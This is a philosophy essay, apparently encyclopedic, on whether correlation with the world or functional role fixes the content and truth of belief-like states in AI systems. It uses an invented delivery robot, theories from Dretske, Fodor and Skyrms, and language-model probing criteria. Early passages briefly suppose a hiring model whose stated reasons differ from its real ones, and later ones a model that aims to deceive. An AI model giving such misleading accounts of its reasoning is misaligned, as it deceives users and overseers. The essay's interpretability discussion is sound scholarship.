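# Truth and meaning in the belief-like states of artificial systems: correlation with the world or functional role

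## What is a belief-like state, and what would make it true?

A belief-like state is an internal state of a system that represents how things are and guides the system's behaviour accordingly. Human beliefs are the familiar example. Someone who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella. Some artificial systems have states that seem broadly similar. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes long lists of numbers as it processes a sentence, and some of these numbers seem to differ between true sentences and false ones. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these states is a belief in the full human sense, but many of the interesting questions about them can be studied without settling that dispute.

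Belief-like states in AI systems are partly of practical interest. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. The stated reasons may have little to do with the real ones, and the employer may be unable to tell without some way to find out what the model internally takes to be true.

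### Three questions

Take a delivery robot with an internal state, W. When W is on, the robot takes a slower covered route, and when W is off it takes the direct one. W tends to be on when it rains. (The robot is invented, to keep the arithmetic easy later.) Is W a true belief about the weather? That looks like one question, but it contains three:

- What fixes W's content? Content is what a state says is the case. W might say that it is raining, or that the pavement is wet, or something vaguer about bad conditions.
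- What makes W belief-like? A state can concern rain and still be a wish for rain, or a supposition for the sake of planning.
- How can anyone check whether W is true? An engineer could look out of the window or read a rain gauge, and either check can go wrong.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A perfect rain gauge would show the engineer the weather every morning, but it wouldn't help her find out whether W is about the weather.

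People treat these questions as one because a single experiment can seem to answer them all. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside a language model that is present for true sentences and absent for false ones. To conclude that the model believes the sentences with the pattern, and that the experiment measured how often its beliefs are right, the researcher must assume that the pattern marks truth rather than, say, popularity, and that the model treats the marked sentences as a believer would. Goldstein and Levinstein separate at least some of these issues in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they ask first whether language models have internal representations and then whether they have the right dispositions to act.

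### Propositions, attitudes and truth conditions

Most contemporary philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. An attitude is the stance someone takes towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", with a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may doubt or fear the same proposition, so knowing a state's content isn't enough to tell whether the state is a belief.

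A truth condition is how the world must be for a state with a given content to be true. One minimal principle connects the two:

> A state with the content that p is true if and only if p.

A state with the content that it is raining is true if it is raining, and otherwise not. This minimal principle is meant to be largely empty. It doesn't explain what truth consists in, which theories of truth disagree about, or how the state came by its content. But it does imply that neither strong conviction nor usefulness makes a state true. If a robot stays dry because of a false state, the state is still false. A state misrepresents when its content is false on some occasion. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks rain has a one-in-four chance. If it then rains, that person was neither simply right nor simply wrong, and the minimal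 principle doesn't provide a way to grade that credence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones by their direction of fit, which can differ even when their content is the same. A belief ought to fit the world, so if the two don't match, the belief is at fault. A desire is not at fault when the world doesn't match it. Someone who wants rain on a dry day has made no mistake, and any change should be in the weather rather than the desire.

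Direction of fit does not obviously separate belief from supposition, though. A cricket fan may suppose that it is raining to work out whether the organisers will cancel the match if it is. Her supposition concerns how things are and has the same content as the belief that it is raining, but it won't make her reach for an umbrella. The difference has to lie in what the state responds to and what it does. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe the usual account in terms of inputs, outputs and internal role. Evidence, such as the sight of rain, typically produces the belief. The belief leads to behaviour that would tend to satisfy the person's desires if its content were true, and the person treats that content as a fixed point when reasoning about other things. Philosophers sometimes speak of sentences in a "belief box", which is only a metaphor for this difference in function.

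None of this ties a belief to one particular action. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think the umbrella will keep the water off. Likewise, taking a covered route in the rain makes sense for the robot only if it has something like the aim of keeping the parcels dry. W might instead be just a command, "take the covered route", which the wheels can carry out or fail to carry out but which cannot be true. It would count against that reading if W responded to several signs of bad weather and also influenced other decisions, such as whether to close the lid.

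### Belief-like states without minds

Chalmers avoids the objection that robots have no minds, and so no beliefs or aims, by using broader terms. His "generalised propositional attitudes" need not be beliefs or desires in the everyday sense. They can often be called "models" and "goals", which involve fewer assumptions. The objects of these attitudes need not resemble sentences either. A mouse's map-like representation of places can be right or wrong although it contains no sentences, and a theorist can describe its content as a spatial structure or as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that fit it.

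Chalmers's simplest case is the thermostat. It plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, and it has the goal that the temperature be 70. Both states concern the temperature of the same room, but they have different roles. If they were swapped, so that the reading was 70 and the target 60, the heating should stay off. This distinction doesn't depend on whether a thermostat has a mind. Chalmers grants that it takes work to define exactly when a system has such states, and he leaves room for a separate project of finding out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for the states of language models.

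If the criteria for belief-like states are loose enough to include thermostats, we learn little about a system from the bare claim that it has them. It is more informative to ask how much of the role of belief a given state fills.

Dispositionalists would not start by looking for an internal state, because they hold that to believe something is to be ready to behave in certain ways, whatever is going on inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines without knowing how he works inside. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people attributed beliefs to one another successfully long before brain science, but they argue that language models put us in the opposite position, with little behaviour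 to go on and complete access to the internal workings. Their point about behaviour is now somewhat out of date. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes "agents" that combine language models with external tools and databases, and such systems do much more than answer questions. We still have access to the internal workings, which is a good reason to study them alongside behaviour.

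### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list. The numbers the model computes at a layer for a given input are that layer's activations. The model uses the last token's activations at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjust its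 weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In fine-tuning, they train it further on sample conversations and human ratings of its answers, so that it can follow instructions and hold a conversation. A probe is a separate, much smaller model that researchers train to detect some property from the activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives a simple example. The probe receives the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true" and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "false", but never the sentences themselves. Researchers then test how well it labels other statements.

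Probes measure what is active in a network at a given moment. Chalmers distinguishes such active judgements from standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode active attitudes and its weights encode standing ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that what a system was trained to do doesn't settle how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. Some sceptics nevertheless conclude that because pretraining rewards only next-token prediction, a language model only predicts and so has nothing like beliefs. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, and add that fine-tuning trains models for other things besides prediction. These objections don't show that language models do have belief-like states,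 which remains an open question until someone examines a trained model.

### Four graded criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, with no set threshold. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions where one would expect the system to have true beliefs. If a model does well partly because it has things right, attributing beliefs to it helps explain its success. If its internal marks for truth were poor and the errors made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in attributing beliefs to it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the interpreter of an unknown language, who begins with whether there are chairs in the room rather than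 with monetary policy. They link this to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says that an interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. A language model can fairly be tested on "Paris is the capital of France" but not on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". They admit that reasonableness might be the more appealing standard in philosophy, since a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could be blameless and wrong about nearly everything. They choose accuracy because it is much easier to test and better at explaining success. A serious weakness of this standard is that, on settled, uncontroversial statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

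A believer's view must also be more or less consistent. Coherence covers logical consistency (or, for credences, the rules of probability) and stability when someone rephrases a sentence. If a method shows that a model accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should show the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them. Otherwise it becomes hard to say what the model's view is. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but coherent credences in the two possibilities must add up to 1. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, though, because the sentences that are true in some imaginary world are also consistent with one another.

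Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects. If a probe reads truth correctly for the locations of cities but fails for the relative sizes of numbers, the state scores low on uniformity. Even a code that is merely reversed from one subject to the other counts as a different code. The requirement matters because researchers want to calibrate a method on questions with known answers and then use it where they don't know what the model takes to be true.

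Use is the criterion closest to the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action. It requires the model to draw on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it determines its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a shopper who wants to save money and has found two similar record players, one for $50 and one for $75. Suppose a researcher pushes the model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Such tests are hard to design because what a belief leads to depends on everything else in the system. True beliefs are equally useful to a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will produce quite different outputs.

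These criteria are partly pragmatic, as Herrmann and Levinstein say. Herrmann and Levinstein want a state that plays the role of belief in the system and is also useful to the people interpreting it. Uniformity shows this most clearly. A model might track truth with a different code for each topic. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth that researchers could find and read. With better tools, the same model might score as uniform, so a low score can reflect the method as much as the model. That seems acceptable in a guide to research, but it makes the criteria a poor definition of belief.

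Friedman and Duede raise a different worry. They argue that a state could meet all four criteria and still be acceptance rather than belief, and that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, which people sometimes do without believing it. Acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, whereas belief is supposed to follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts. A robot that treated the pavement as wet whenever it carried a fragile parcel, whatever its sensors registered, would accept that the pavement was wet without believing it. Measuring accuracy does little to separate the two, because the test sets consist of uncontroversial facts, and on these what a system accepts and what it believes will mostly coincide. Varying the stakes while holding the evidence fixed would be a better test. The four criteria have become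 a working standard. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have measured language models against all of them.

### The robot's record

The accuracy criterion assumes that we already know what the state represents. This assumption is easy to overlook with language models, because the researcher feeds in a sentence that seems to supply the content. The delivery robot has only a state that is on or off, with no sentence to suggest its content.

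Suppose that over 1,000 days it rains on 200. On 50 of the dry days a street cleaner wets the pavement. W's record looks like this:

| Kind of day | Days | W on | W off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, pavement wet | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| No rain, cleaner wets the pavement | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| No rain, pavement dry | 750 | 15 | 735 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |

When W is off, we count that as the opposite claim. If W's content is that it is raining, W is right on the 180 rainy days when it is on and the 740 days without rain when it is off, or 920 days in total. If its content is that the pavement is wet, W is right on 225 days when it is on and 735 days when it is off, or 960 in total. The two readings differ only on the 50 days with the cleaner. W is right on the 45 of these when it is on under the wet-pavement reading, and on the 5 when it is off under the rain reading, which accounts for the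 gap of 40.

We can't say how accurate W is until something settles its content. In the spirit of Davidson's charity, one could give W whichever content makes it right more often, which would be "the pavement is wet," with a score of 960 out of 1,000. But a content true on exactly the days W came on would score 1,000, and W could then never be wrong. Measuring how often W comes on when its content is true doesn't settle the matter either, because W comes on for 90% of the rainy days and 90% of the days with a wet pavement, so the two readings tie.

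On a sunny morning after the cleaner has passed, W is on and the robot takes the covered route. W is either misrepresenting the weather or correctly representing the pavement as wet, and the engineer can know everything about the sky and the street without knowing which.

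## Can reliable correlation with the world fix what a state means?

Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age. These connections follow from how wood burns and how trees grow, not from human agreement. The correlation theory, which philosophers call informational semantics, tries to explain the content of internal states in the same way. On this theory, if a state W is about rain, it is because W reliably varies with rain.

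Much of the theory's appeal is that it explains meaning without relying on anything that already has meaning. A correlation between W and the weather exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. If W meant "it is raining" only because the engineer had declared that it did, much as blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers decided so, W's content would come from her thoughts, and we would still have to explain how her thoughts got theirs.

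### Information as certainty

The best-known version comes from a 1981 book by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who restated its central definition in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). In slightly different words:

> A signal carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal and background knowledge k, and less than 1 given k alone.

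A signal can be any event or state, such as a ringing phone or the position of a gauge's needle. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. What people can learn from a signal also depends on what they already know. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino gives the example of a message that John is at neither the gym nor the office. You can work out from it where he is only if you already know that the only other place he could be is the bar.

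W was on for 240 days. It rained on 180 of them, so the probability of rain given W is 0.75. The pavement was wet on 225, so the probability of wet pavement given W is about 0.94. Both probabilities fall short of Dretske's standard, so on his definition W carries neither the information that it is raining nor the information that the pavement is wet.

Dretske set the threshold this high mainly because he worried that with any lower one, information could be lost as it passed from one signal to another. He thought that if one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, it should also carry whatever information the second carries, just as a perfect photocopy of a photocopy loses nothing. If the threshold were 0.78, W would carry the information that the pavement is wet (0.94), and a wet pavement would carry the information that it is raining, because it rained on 200 of the 250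 wet days (0.80). But W wouldn't carry the information that it is raining, because 0.94 times 0.80 is only 0.75. Similarly, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make each of two claims 0.91 probable, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that both claims are true. Dretske also wanted information to give people knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that the ball someone has just drawn is red merely because it came from that bag.

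The usual objection to Dretske's requirement of probability 1 is that hardly any real signal makes anything certain. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, though not fatal to Dretske's general plan. Dretske answered that we always calculate such probabilities while holding some background facts fixed, which he called channel conditions. For example, nobody working out what a voltmeter indicates counts the possibility that its spring has turned to putty. Scarantino accepts that there are some channel conditions but doubts that they help enough. With a doorbell, we may be able to ignore the possibility of broken wires, but not the possibility of children who ring and run away.

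The robot shows a further difficulty. If we treat whatever caused the 15 false alarms on dry days as a fault we can ignore, the pavement was wet on all of the remaining 225 days, so W carries the information that the pavement is wet. It still doesn't carry the information that it is raining, because it rained on only 180 of those days, a probability of 0.80. If we also ignore the street cleaner, that probability rises to 1, and W carries the information that it is raining too. So what W carries depends on whether the cleaner is a possibility worth counting, and we can't settle that from the correlations. Dretske admitted that the choice of channel conditions was partly pragmatic. He didn't think this was an objection, because he found the same looseness in our ordinary talk of knowledge, but it is more awkward for someone who wants correlation alone to fix content.

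### Information as a change in probability

Scarantino proposes a weaker theory that doesn't require certainty. In his theory, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state of affairs, relative to some background data. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who noticed that "this evidence supports the hypothesis" can mean either that the hypothesis is now probable or that it is more probable than before. A positive test for a very rare disease, for example, may make the disease fifty times more likely and still leave it unlikely. Dretske's definition requires both an increase and a final probability of 1, whereas Scarantino's requires only a change.

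In *Signals* (2008), the philosopher Brian Skyrms likewise measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, sets out the calculation. For each state the world might be in, divide the probability of that state given the signal (the posterior) by its probability beforehand (the prior), then take the logarithm to base 2. The answer is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes it less likely and zero if it makes no difference. The full list of these numbers is what Skyrms calls the signal's informational content. For W, when it is on:

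| State of the world | Prior | Posterior | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, pavement wet | 0.20 | 0.75 | +1.91 |
| No rain, cleaner wets the pavement | 0.05 | 0.19 | +1.91 |
| No rain, pavement dry | 0.75 | 0.06 | −3.58 |

Given W, rain is 3.75 times as likely as before, which is about 1.9 bits. A visit from the cleaner also becomes 3.75 times as likely, and so does a wet pavement (from 0.25 to 0.94). Skyrms's measure therefore gives us no reason to say that W is about one of these rather than another.

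Scarantino objects that Skyrms's list doesn't record which states its numbers belong to, which is easily fixed, and that it leaves out the posteriors, which a creature needs in order to know what the world is probably like. He would report both Skyrms's numbers and the posteriors. The posteriors help to describe W, but they are a poor way to choose its content, because a vaguer version of a claim is always at least as probable as the claim itself. For example, "the pavement is wet or it is Tuesday" can't be less probable than "the pavement is wet".

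The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often W is on when a claim is true than when it is false, makes a better case for the wet-pavement reading. W comes on 90% of the time both when it rains and when the pavement is wet. It comes on 7.5% of the time when it doesn't rain (60 days out of 800), a ratio of 12, but only 2% of the time when the pavement is dry (15 days out of 750), a ratio of 45. W therefore separates wet from dry much better than rain from no rain, so if we had to choose between these two contents by strength of correlation, we should choose the pavement.

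### What "reliable" has to mean

All of these numbers come from one record of 1,000 days. A correlation theory needs more than a record, because things can match by accident. Dretske imagines that whenever one person dials a number, a phone happens to ring in an unconnected house. However long this continues, the ringing carries no information about the dialling. Similarly, his thermometer carries information about the temperature of his room but not of yours, even if both rooms are at 72°F. The reading would have been different if his room had been colder, but not if yours had been.

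A reliable correlation, in this sense, is one that would still hold if circumstances changed. Dretske at first required a law of nature to explain the correlation. Scarantino reports that Dretske later required only some condition, lawful or not, that explains why the correlation persists.

Suppose the city sends the cleaner out on 400 of the 800 days without rain, and W responds to wet and dry pavements just as before. W will now be on for 180 rainy days, 360 cleaning days and 8 dry days. The probability of rain given W falls from 0.75 to 0.33, and the likelihood ratio for rain drops from 12 to about 2. The ratio for a wet pavement is still 45. The original record alone would not have shown that W's link with rain, unlike its link with the pavement, depended on how often the cleaner came.

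Accidental matches are a particular danger with neural networks because they have so many internal states to search. If 10,000 states switched on and off at random, like coin tosses, about ten of them would match any given ten-day weather record perfectly. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a similar problem in research on whether large AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. Different models tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and some researchers have concluded from this that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the apparent agreement disappeared, although some agreement about local structure remained. Similarly,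 a probe that separates true sentences from false ones in a single dataset may not do so in others.

### The problem of error

Even a perfectly reliable correlation may not give a state content, because content can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The representation is aimed at the paper, but its content is *cat*, so it is mistaken. Many philosophers think that nothing counts as a representation unless it could be wrong in this way.

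On Dretske's account, information can't be false. If a signal makes it certain that s is F, then s is F, and he regarded "false information" as no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. That is reasonable for information, but a state can have the content that p even when p is false, so having that content isn't the same as carrying the information that p.

Birch shows that Skyrms's theory leaves no room for mistakes, even though it uses degrees of probability. Skyrms says that a signal rules out a state by reducing its probability to zero, and that the signal's propositional content is that one of the remaining states obtains. For that content to be false, someone must send the signal in a state that it rules out. But Skyrms treats these probabilities as frequencies, so if anyone ever sends the signal in that state, the probability wasn't zero and the signal didn't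 rule the state out. W has been on in all three kinds of conditions, so it rules out nothing and its propositional content is trivial. If it had never been on when the pavement was dry, its content would have been "rain or cleaner", but even one false alarm would show that W had never had that content, rather than make W wrong.

### The disjunction problem

If a state means whatever causes it, it is hard to explain how the state could ever be mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a person's brain occurs when she sees dogs, and also when she sees a fox in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that she has mistaken the fox for one. But on this view the state could equally mean "dog or fox", and she would have been right both times. The same problem arises with vervet monkeys, which Birch notes sometimes give their leopard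 alarm for a cheetah.

For the robot, the corresponding content is "rain or street cleaner". The engineer who thinks W means rain will want to call the 45 mornings with the cleaner mistakes, while a defender of the disjunctive reading will say that W was right on all of them. Appealing to better correlation won't settle the matter in the engineer's favour, because W correlates better with "rain or street cleaner" than with rain. The content we met earlier, true on exactly the days W came on, is the extreme case, with an infinite likelihood ratio. If we choose content by strength of correlation, we can always improve the correlation by widening the content to cover the apparent mistakes, until W is never mistaken.

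An obvious reply is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions. On this view, which goes back to the philosopher Dennis Stampe, the fox doesn't count because the light was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists several problems with this. We could as well say that the state means "dog in good light", or that it means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light. We would also want a reason for calling the conditions normal, since street cleaning is a normal event in the robot's city.

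### Which link in the chain?

When W comes on in the rain, the rain has wet the pavement and changed how it reflects light. A sensor has then produced a voltage, which has switched W on. Why should W be about the rain, or even the pavement, rather than the reflection or the voltage? Philosophers sometimes call this the distality or distance problem.

Correlation tends to favour a state's nearer causes as its content. If all of W's information about the street comes through the sensor, W can't track the street more closely than it tracks the sensor. The voltage was presumably high on most of the false-alarm days, so if W means that the voltage is high, it was probably right on those days too. The robot would then almost never be wrong, but none of its belief-like states would be about anything outside it.

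Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is meant to avoid some of these problems by limiting what a term can mean. It covers only terms for natural kinds, such as dogs or gold, and a term's content is the kind that triggers it in the largest share of encounters with that kind. The limit is meant to exclude contents like "dog or distant fox" and patterns on the retina. If we stretch the theory to cover our robot, rain and the cleaner tie at 90%, and a wet pavement isn't an obvious natural kind. Without the limit, the voltage would probably have the highest share and so be the content.

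### Dretske's learning period

Dretske answered the problem of error by separating the information a state carries on one occasion from the information it developed to carry. Blue ink on a map means water even where the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place, because its job is to carry information about water. Dretske thought states in the brain could get their jobs from learning rather than from a mapmaker. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with corrections, until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds.

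Suppose the robot has a 100-day learning period in which engineers correct W whenever it is wrong about the rain, and the street cleaner happens to be on strike for all of it. When the strike ends, the cleaner wets the pavement and W comes on. Dretske can now say that W is mistaken, as we wanted.

Fodor made two objections. The first is that there may be no principled point at which learning ends, since children (and many machines) keep adjusting while they use what they have learned. The second, more serious objection is that if the cleaner had visited on day 99, W would have come on then too, so it is unclear why we should say that W learned to indicate rain rather than "rain or cleaner". Appealing to the engineers' intention to teach it about rain would explain W's content by the content of their intentions, which the theory was meant to avoid.

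I think Dretske has a better answer for the robot than for the child. Suppose the corrections came from a rain gauge wired to W, which operated from day to day without involving anyone's intentions. If the cleaner had come on day 99, the gauge would have corrected W for switching on. That difference between rain and the cleaner is a physical fact about the training, not about what W correlates with, so if Dretske relies on it, correlation no longer fixes content by itself.

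Dretske's account also has an internal problem. He asks why a child who has learned to recognise water hasn't learned to recognise oxygen atoms, which every sample of water contains. His answer is to look at which properties actually cause the child's response, which we can find out by trying rust or air. But the test that rules out oxygen also favours causes closer to the sensor than rain. The engineers could wet the pavement on a dry day. If W comes on, the wet pavement caused its response all along, and W has learned about pavements even though the engineers corrected it for rain. W's responses to the cleaner's visits are then no longer errors. If the engineers make the pavement shine without wetting it and W still comes on, it seems to have learned about shine.

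### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory doesn't use a learning period. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Foxes cause the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it if foxes didn't. Roughly, a state means X if:

- it is a law that Xs cause the state;
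- anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at the time, and isn't just a fact about how the links came about.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food.

The theory clearly rules out the rain reading. Suppose an awning keeps rain off the pavement. Rain no longer switches W on, but the cleaner still does, so the cleaner's effect on W does not depend on the rain's. Both effects do depend on wet pavements switching W on, because if W were insensitive to wet pavements, neither rain nor the cleaner would affect it. Under the awning, by contrast, a wet pavement would still switch W on. So far, the theory seems to show that W means the pavement is wet.

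But we can repeat the procedure one step further inside the system. Suppose W relies on a single sensor for shine. If we coat the stones so that they look dull when wet, wet pavements no longer switch W on, but a high sensor reading still does. If we instead disconnect the sensor from W, neither a high reading nor a wet pavement switches W on. By the same reasoning as before, W means that the sensor reading is high. Adding a microphone that picks up splashing doesn't restore the meaning "wet pavement". Wet pavements can then still switch W on through the microphone if we break the sensor's link to W, or through the sensor if we break the microphone's link. No single link supports all the others, so the theory gives W no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both versions of this problem using the perception of dogs as an example.

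Other causes don't fit the pattern. A technician could switch W on with a wire, and this would work even if wet pavements didn't switch it on. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make the same point about microelectrodes in the brain. If nearly any brain state can be triggered this way, hardly any will meet Fodor's second condition.

Several critics have also asked why the dependence should exist, that is, why foxes could cause a certain pattern of chemical events in the brain only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the pattern means dog and we sometimes mistake foxes for dogs, but Fodor can't use it, because the dependence is supposed to explain the meaning. The same difficulty arises when the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes someone think of dogs when none are around. It is hard to explain why the question has this effect without mentioning what the words and the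 thought mean.

### What correlation is good for

Correlation still matters. Without W, a robot that took the covered route on 240 days picked at random would be under cover on about 48 of the 200 rainy days. With W, it is under cover on 180 of them. This benefit doesn't depend on what W means, but it would vanish if W stopped varying with the weather. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea uses the term "exploitable correlational information". The term is useful because a correlation can exist without anything exploiting it, and a single state usually correlates with several things.

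A second robot could have the same sensor and the same W, with the same correlations, but use W to slow its wheels on slippery ground. On the 45 mornings when the cleaner sets W off, the first robot makes a pointless detour, while the second would slow down on wet pavement, as it should.

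## Can a state's role in inference and action fix what it means?

The two robots with the same sensor and the same W differ only in what W makes them do. The role theory already appeals to anyone who thinks W means rain in the robot that changes its route and wet pavement in the one that slows its wheels. On this theory, a state's content depends on what it does in inference and action, so two states with identical causes can have different contents.

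Philosophers have developed the idea in three main ways. Conceptual role semantics starts from a state's links with other thoughts. Success semantics starts from the conditions in which actions based on the state achieve their aim. Interpretationists look for the whole set of beliefs and goals that best makes sense of what a system does.

### Links between thoughts

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) describes the meaning of a representation as its role in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes what the representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. It excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts may have for the immune system. Block traces the contemporary view largely to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field.

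The theory works best for words like "and". If someone is ready to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and p from "p and q", that seems to be enough for them to mean *and*. The theory also suits scientific terms that nobody can define one at a time. As Block points out, students of Newton's mechanics learn what "force" and "mass" mean by using the terms together to solve problems, not from definitions in simpler words.

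Most beliefs, by contrast, have hardly any role of their own. *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* gives the example of the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola, which has a definite content but no obvious use. Its content comes from the concepts in it, which you use in many other thoughts. W is only on or off and has no such parts, so its conceptual role has to consist of its links to the robot's other states.

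Suppose the robot also has a frost sensor, and W and the frost sensor together switch on a state that makes it avoid steep streets. W then works like a premise about wet pavement, since wet pavements freeze. If W instead made the robot avoid the riverside path for the next few hours, it would work more like a premise about rain, which can make the river rise. These links would separate the two readings even in a city with no street cleaner, where the pavement was wet exactly when it rained and the robot's record fit both readings equally well. This is an advantage over the correlation theory, but using the links this way assumes that we already know which of the robot's other states concern ice and which concern the river.

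The best-known application to language models is Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), a reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use two people's words by eavesdropping on their conversation but couldn't pick out a coconut. They concluded that a system trained only on text can't acquire meanings. Piantadosi and Hill answer that reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for, can't be what gives most words their meaning. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass or larger than a house. Nobody has considered everything that could be a stamp, but we know that people pay for one and attach it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "letter", "pay" and "deliver" has therefore learned part of what "stamp" means.

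They argue that text can teach a model these relations because human thinking produced the text, roughly as measurements of the moon's movement can reveal gravity. They don't claim that current models have everything humans have. In their view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role. Adding it would enrich a meaning that was already there, as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water.

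Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity. The distances between a model's internal representations of words match human judgements of how alike the words' meanings are, and the match had improved as the models did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires more than this, including sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. "Cat" and "dog" are similar in meaning, for example, but being a cat does not imply being a dog. Piantadosi and Hill also point to models' success at stories and quantitative problems, which bears more directly on inference. Their argument is still a standard one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it first among the replies to sceptics about meaning in language models.

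### Beliefs as conditions for success

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that won't eat certain caterpillars. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the central passage. The chicken's behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we could call any set of actions that is useful exactly when p is the case a belief that p. J. T. Whyte developed this in 1990 into a general principle, which in slightly different words is:

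> A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it would cause, in combination with a desire, will fulfil that desire.

Whyte's principle is meant to explain how a belief gets its truth condition, not what truth is. It differs from the pragmatist idea that truth is a kind of usefulness.

To apply it to the first robot, we need to know what the robot wants. Assume that only water from above can wet the parcels, and that the covered route always keeps them dry. Suppose first that the robot wants dry parcels without needless delay:

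| Weather | Covered route (W on) | Direct route (W off) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Succeeds | Fails, because the parcels get wet |
| No rain, cleaner wets the pavement | Fails, because the delay is needless | Succeeds |
| No rain, pavement dry | Fails, because the delay is needless | Succeeds |

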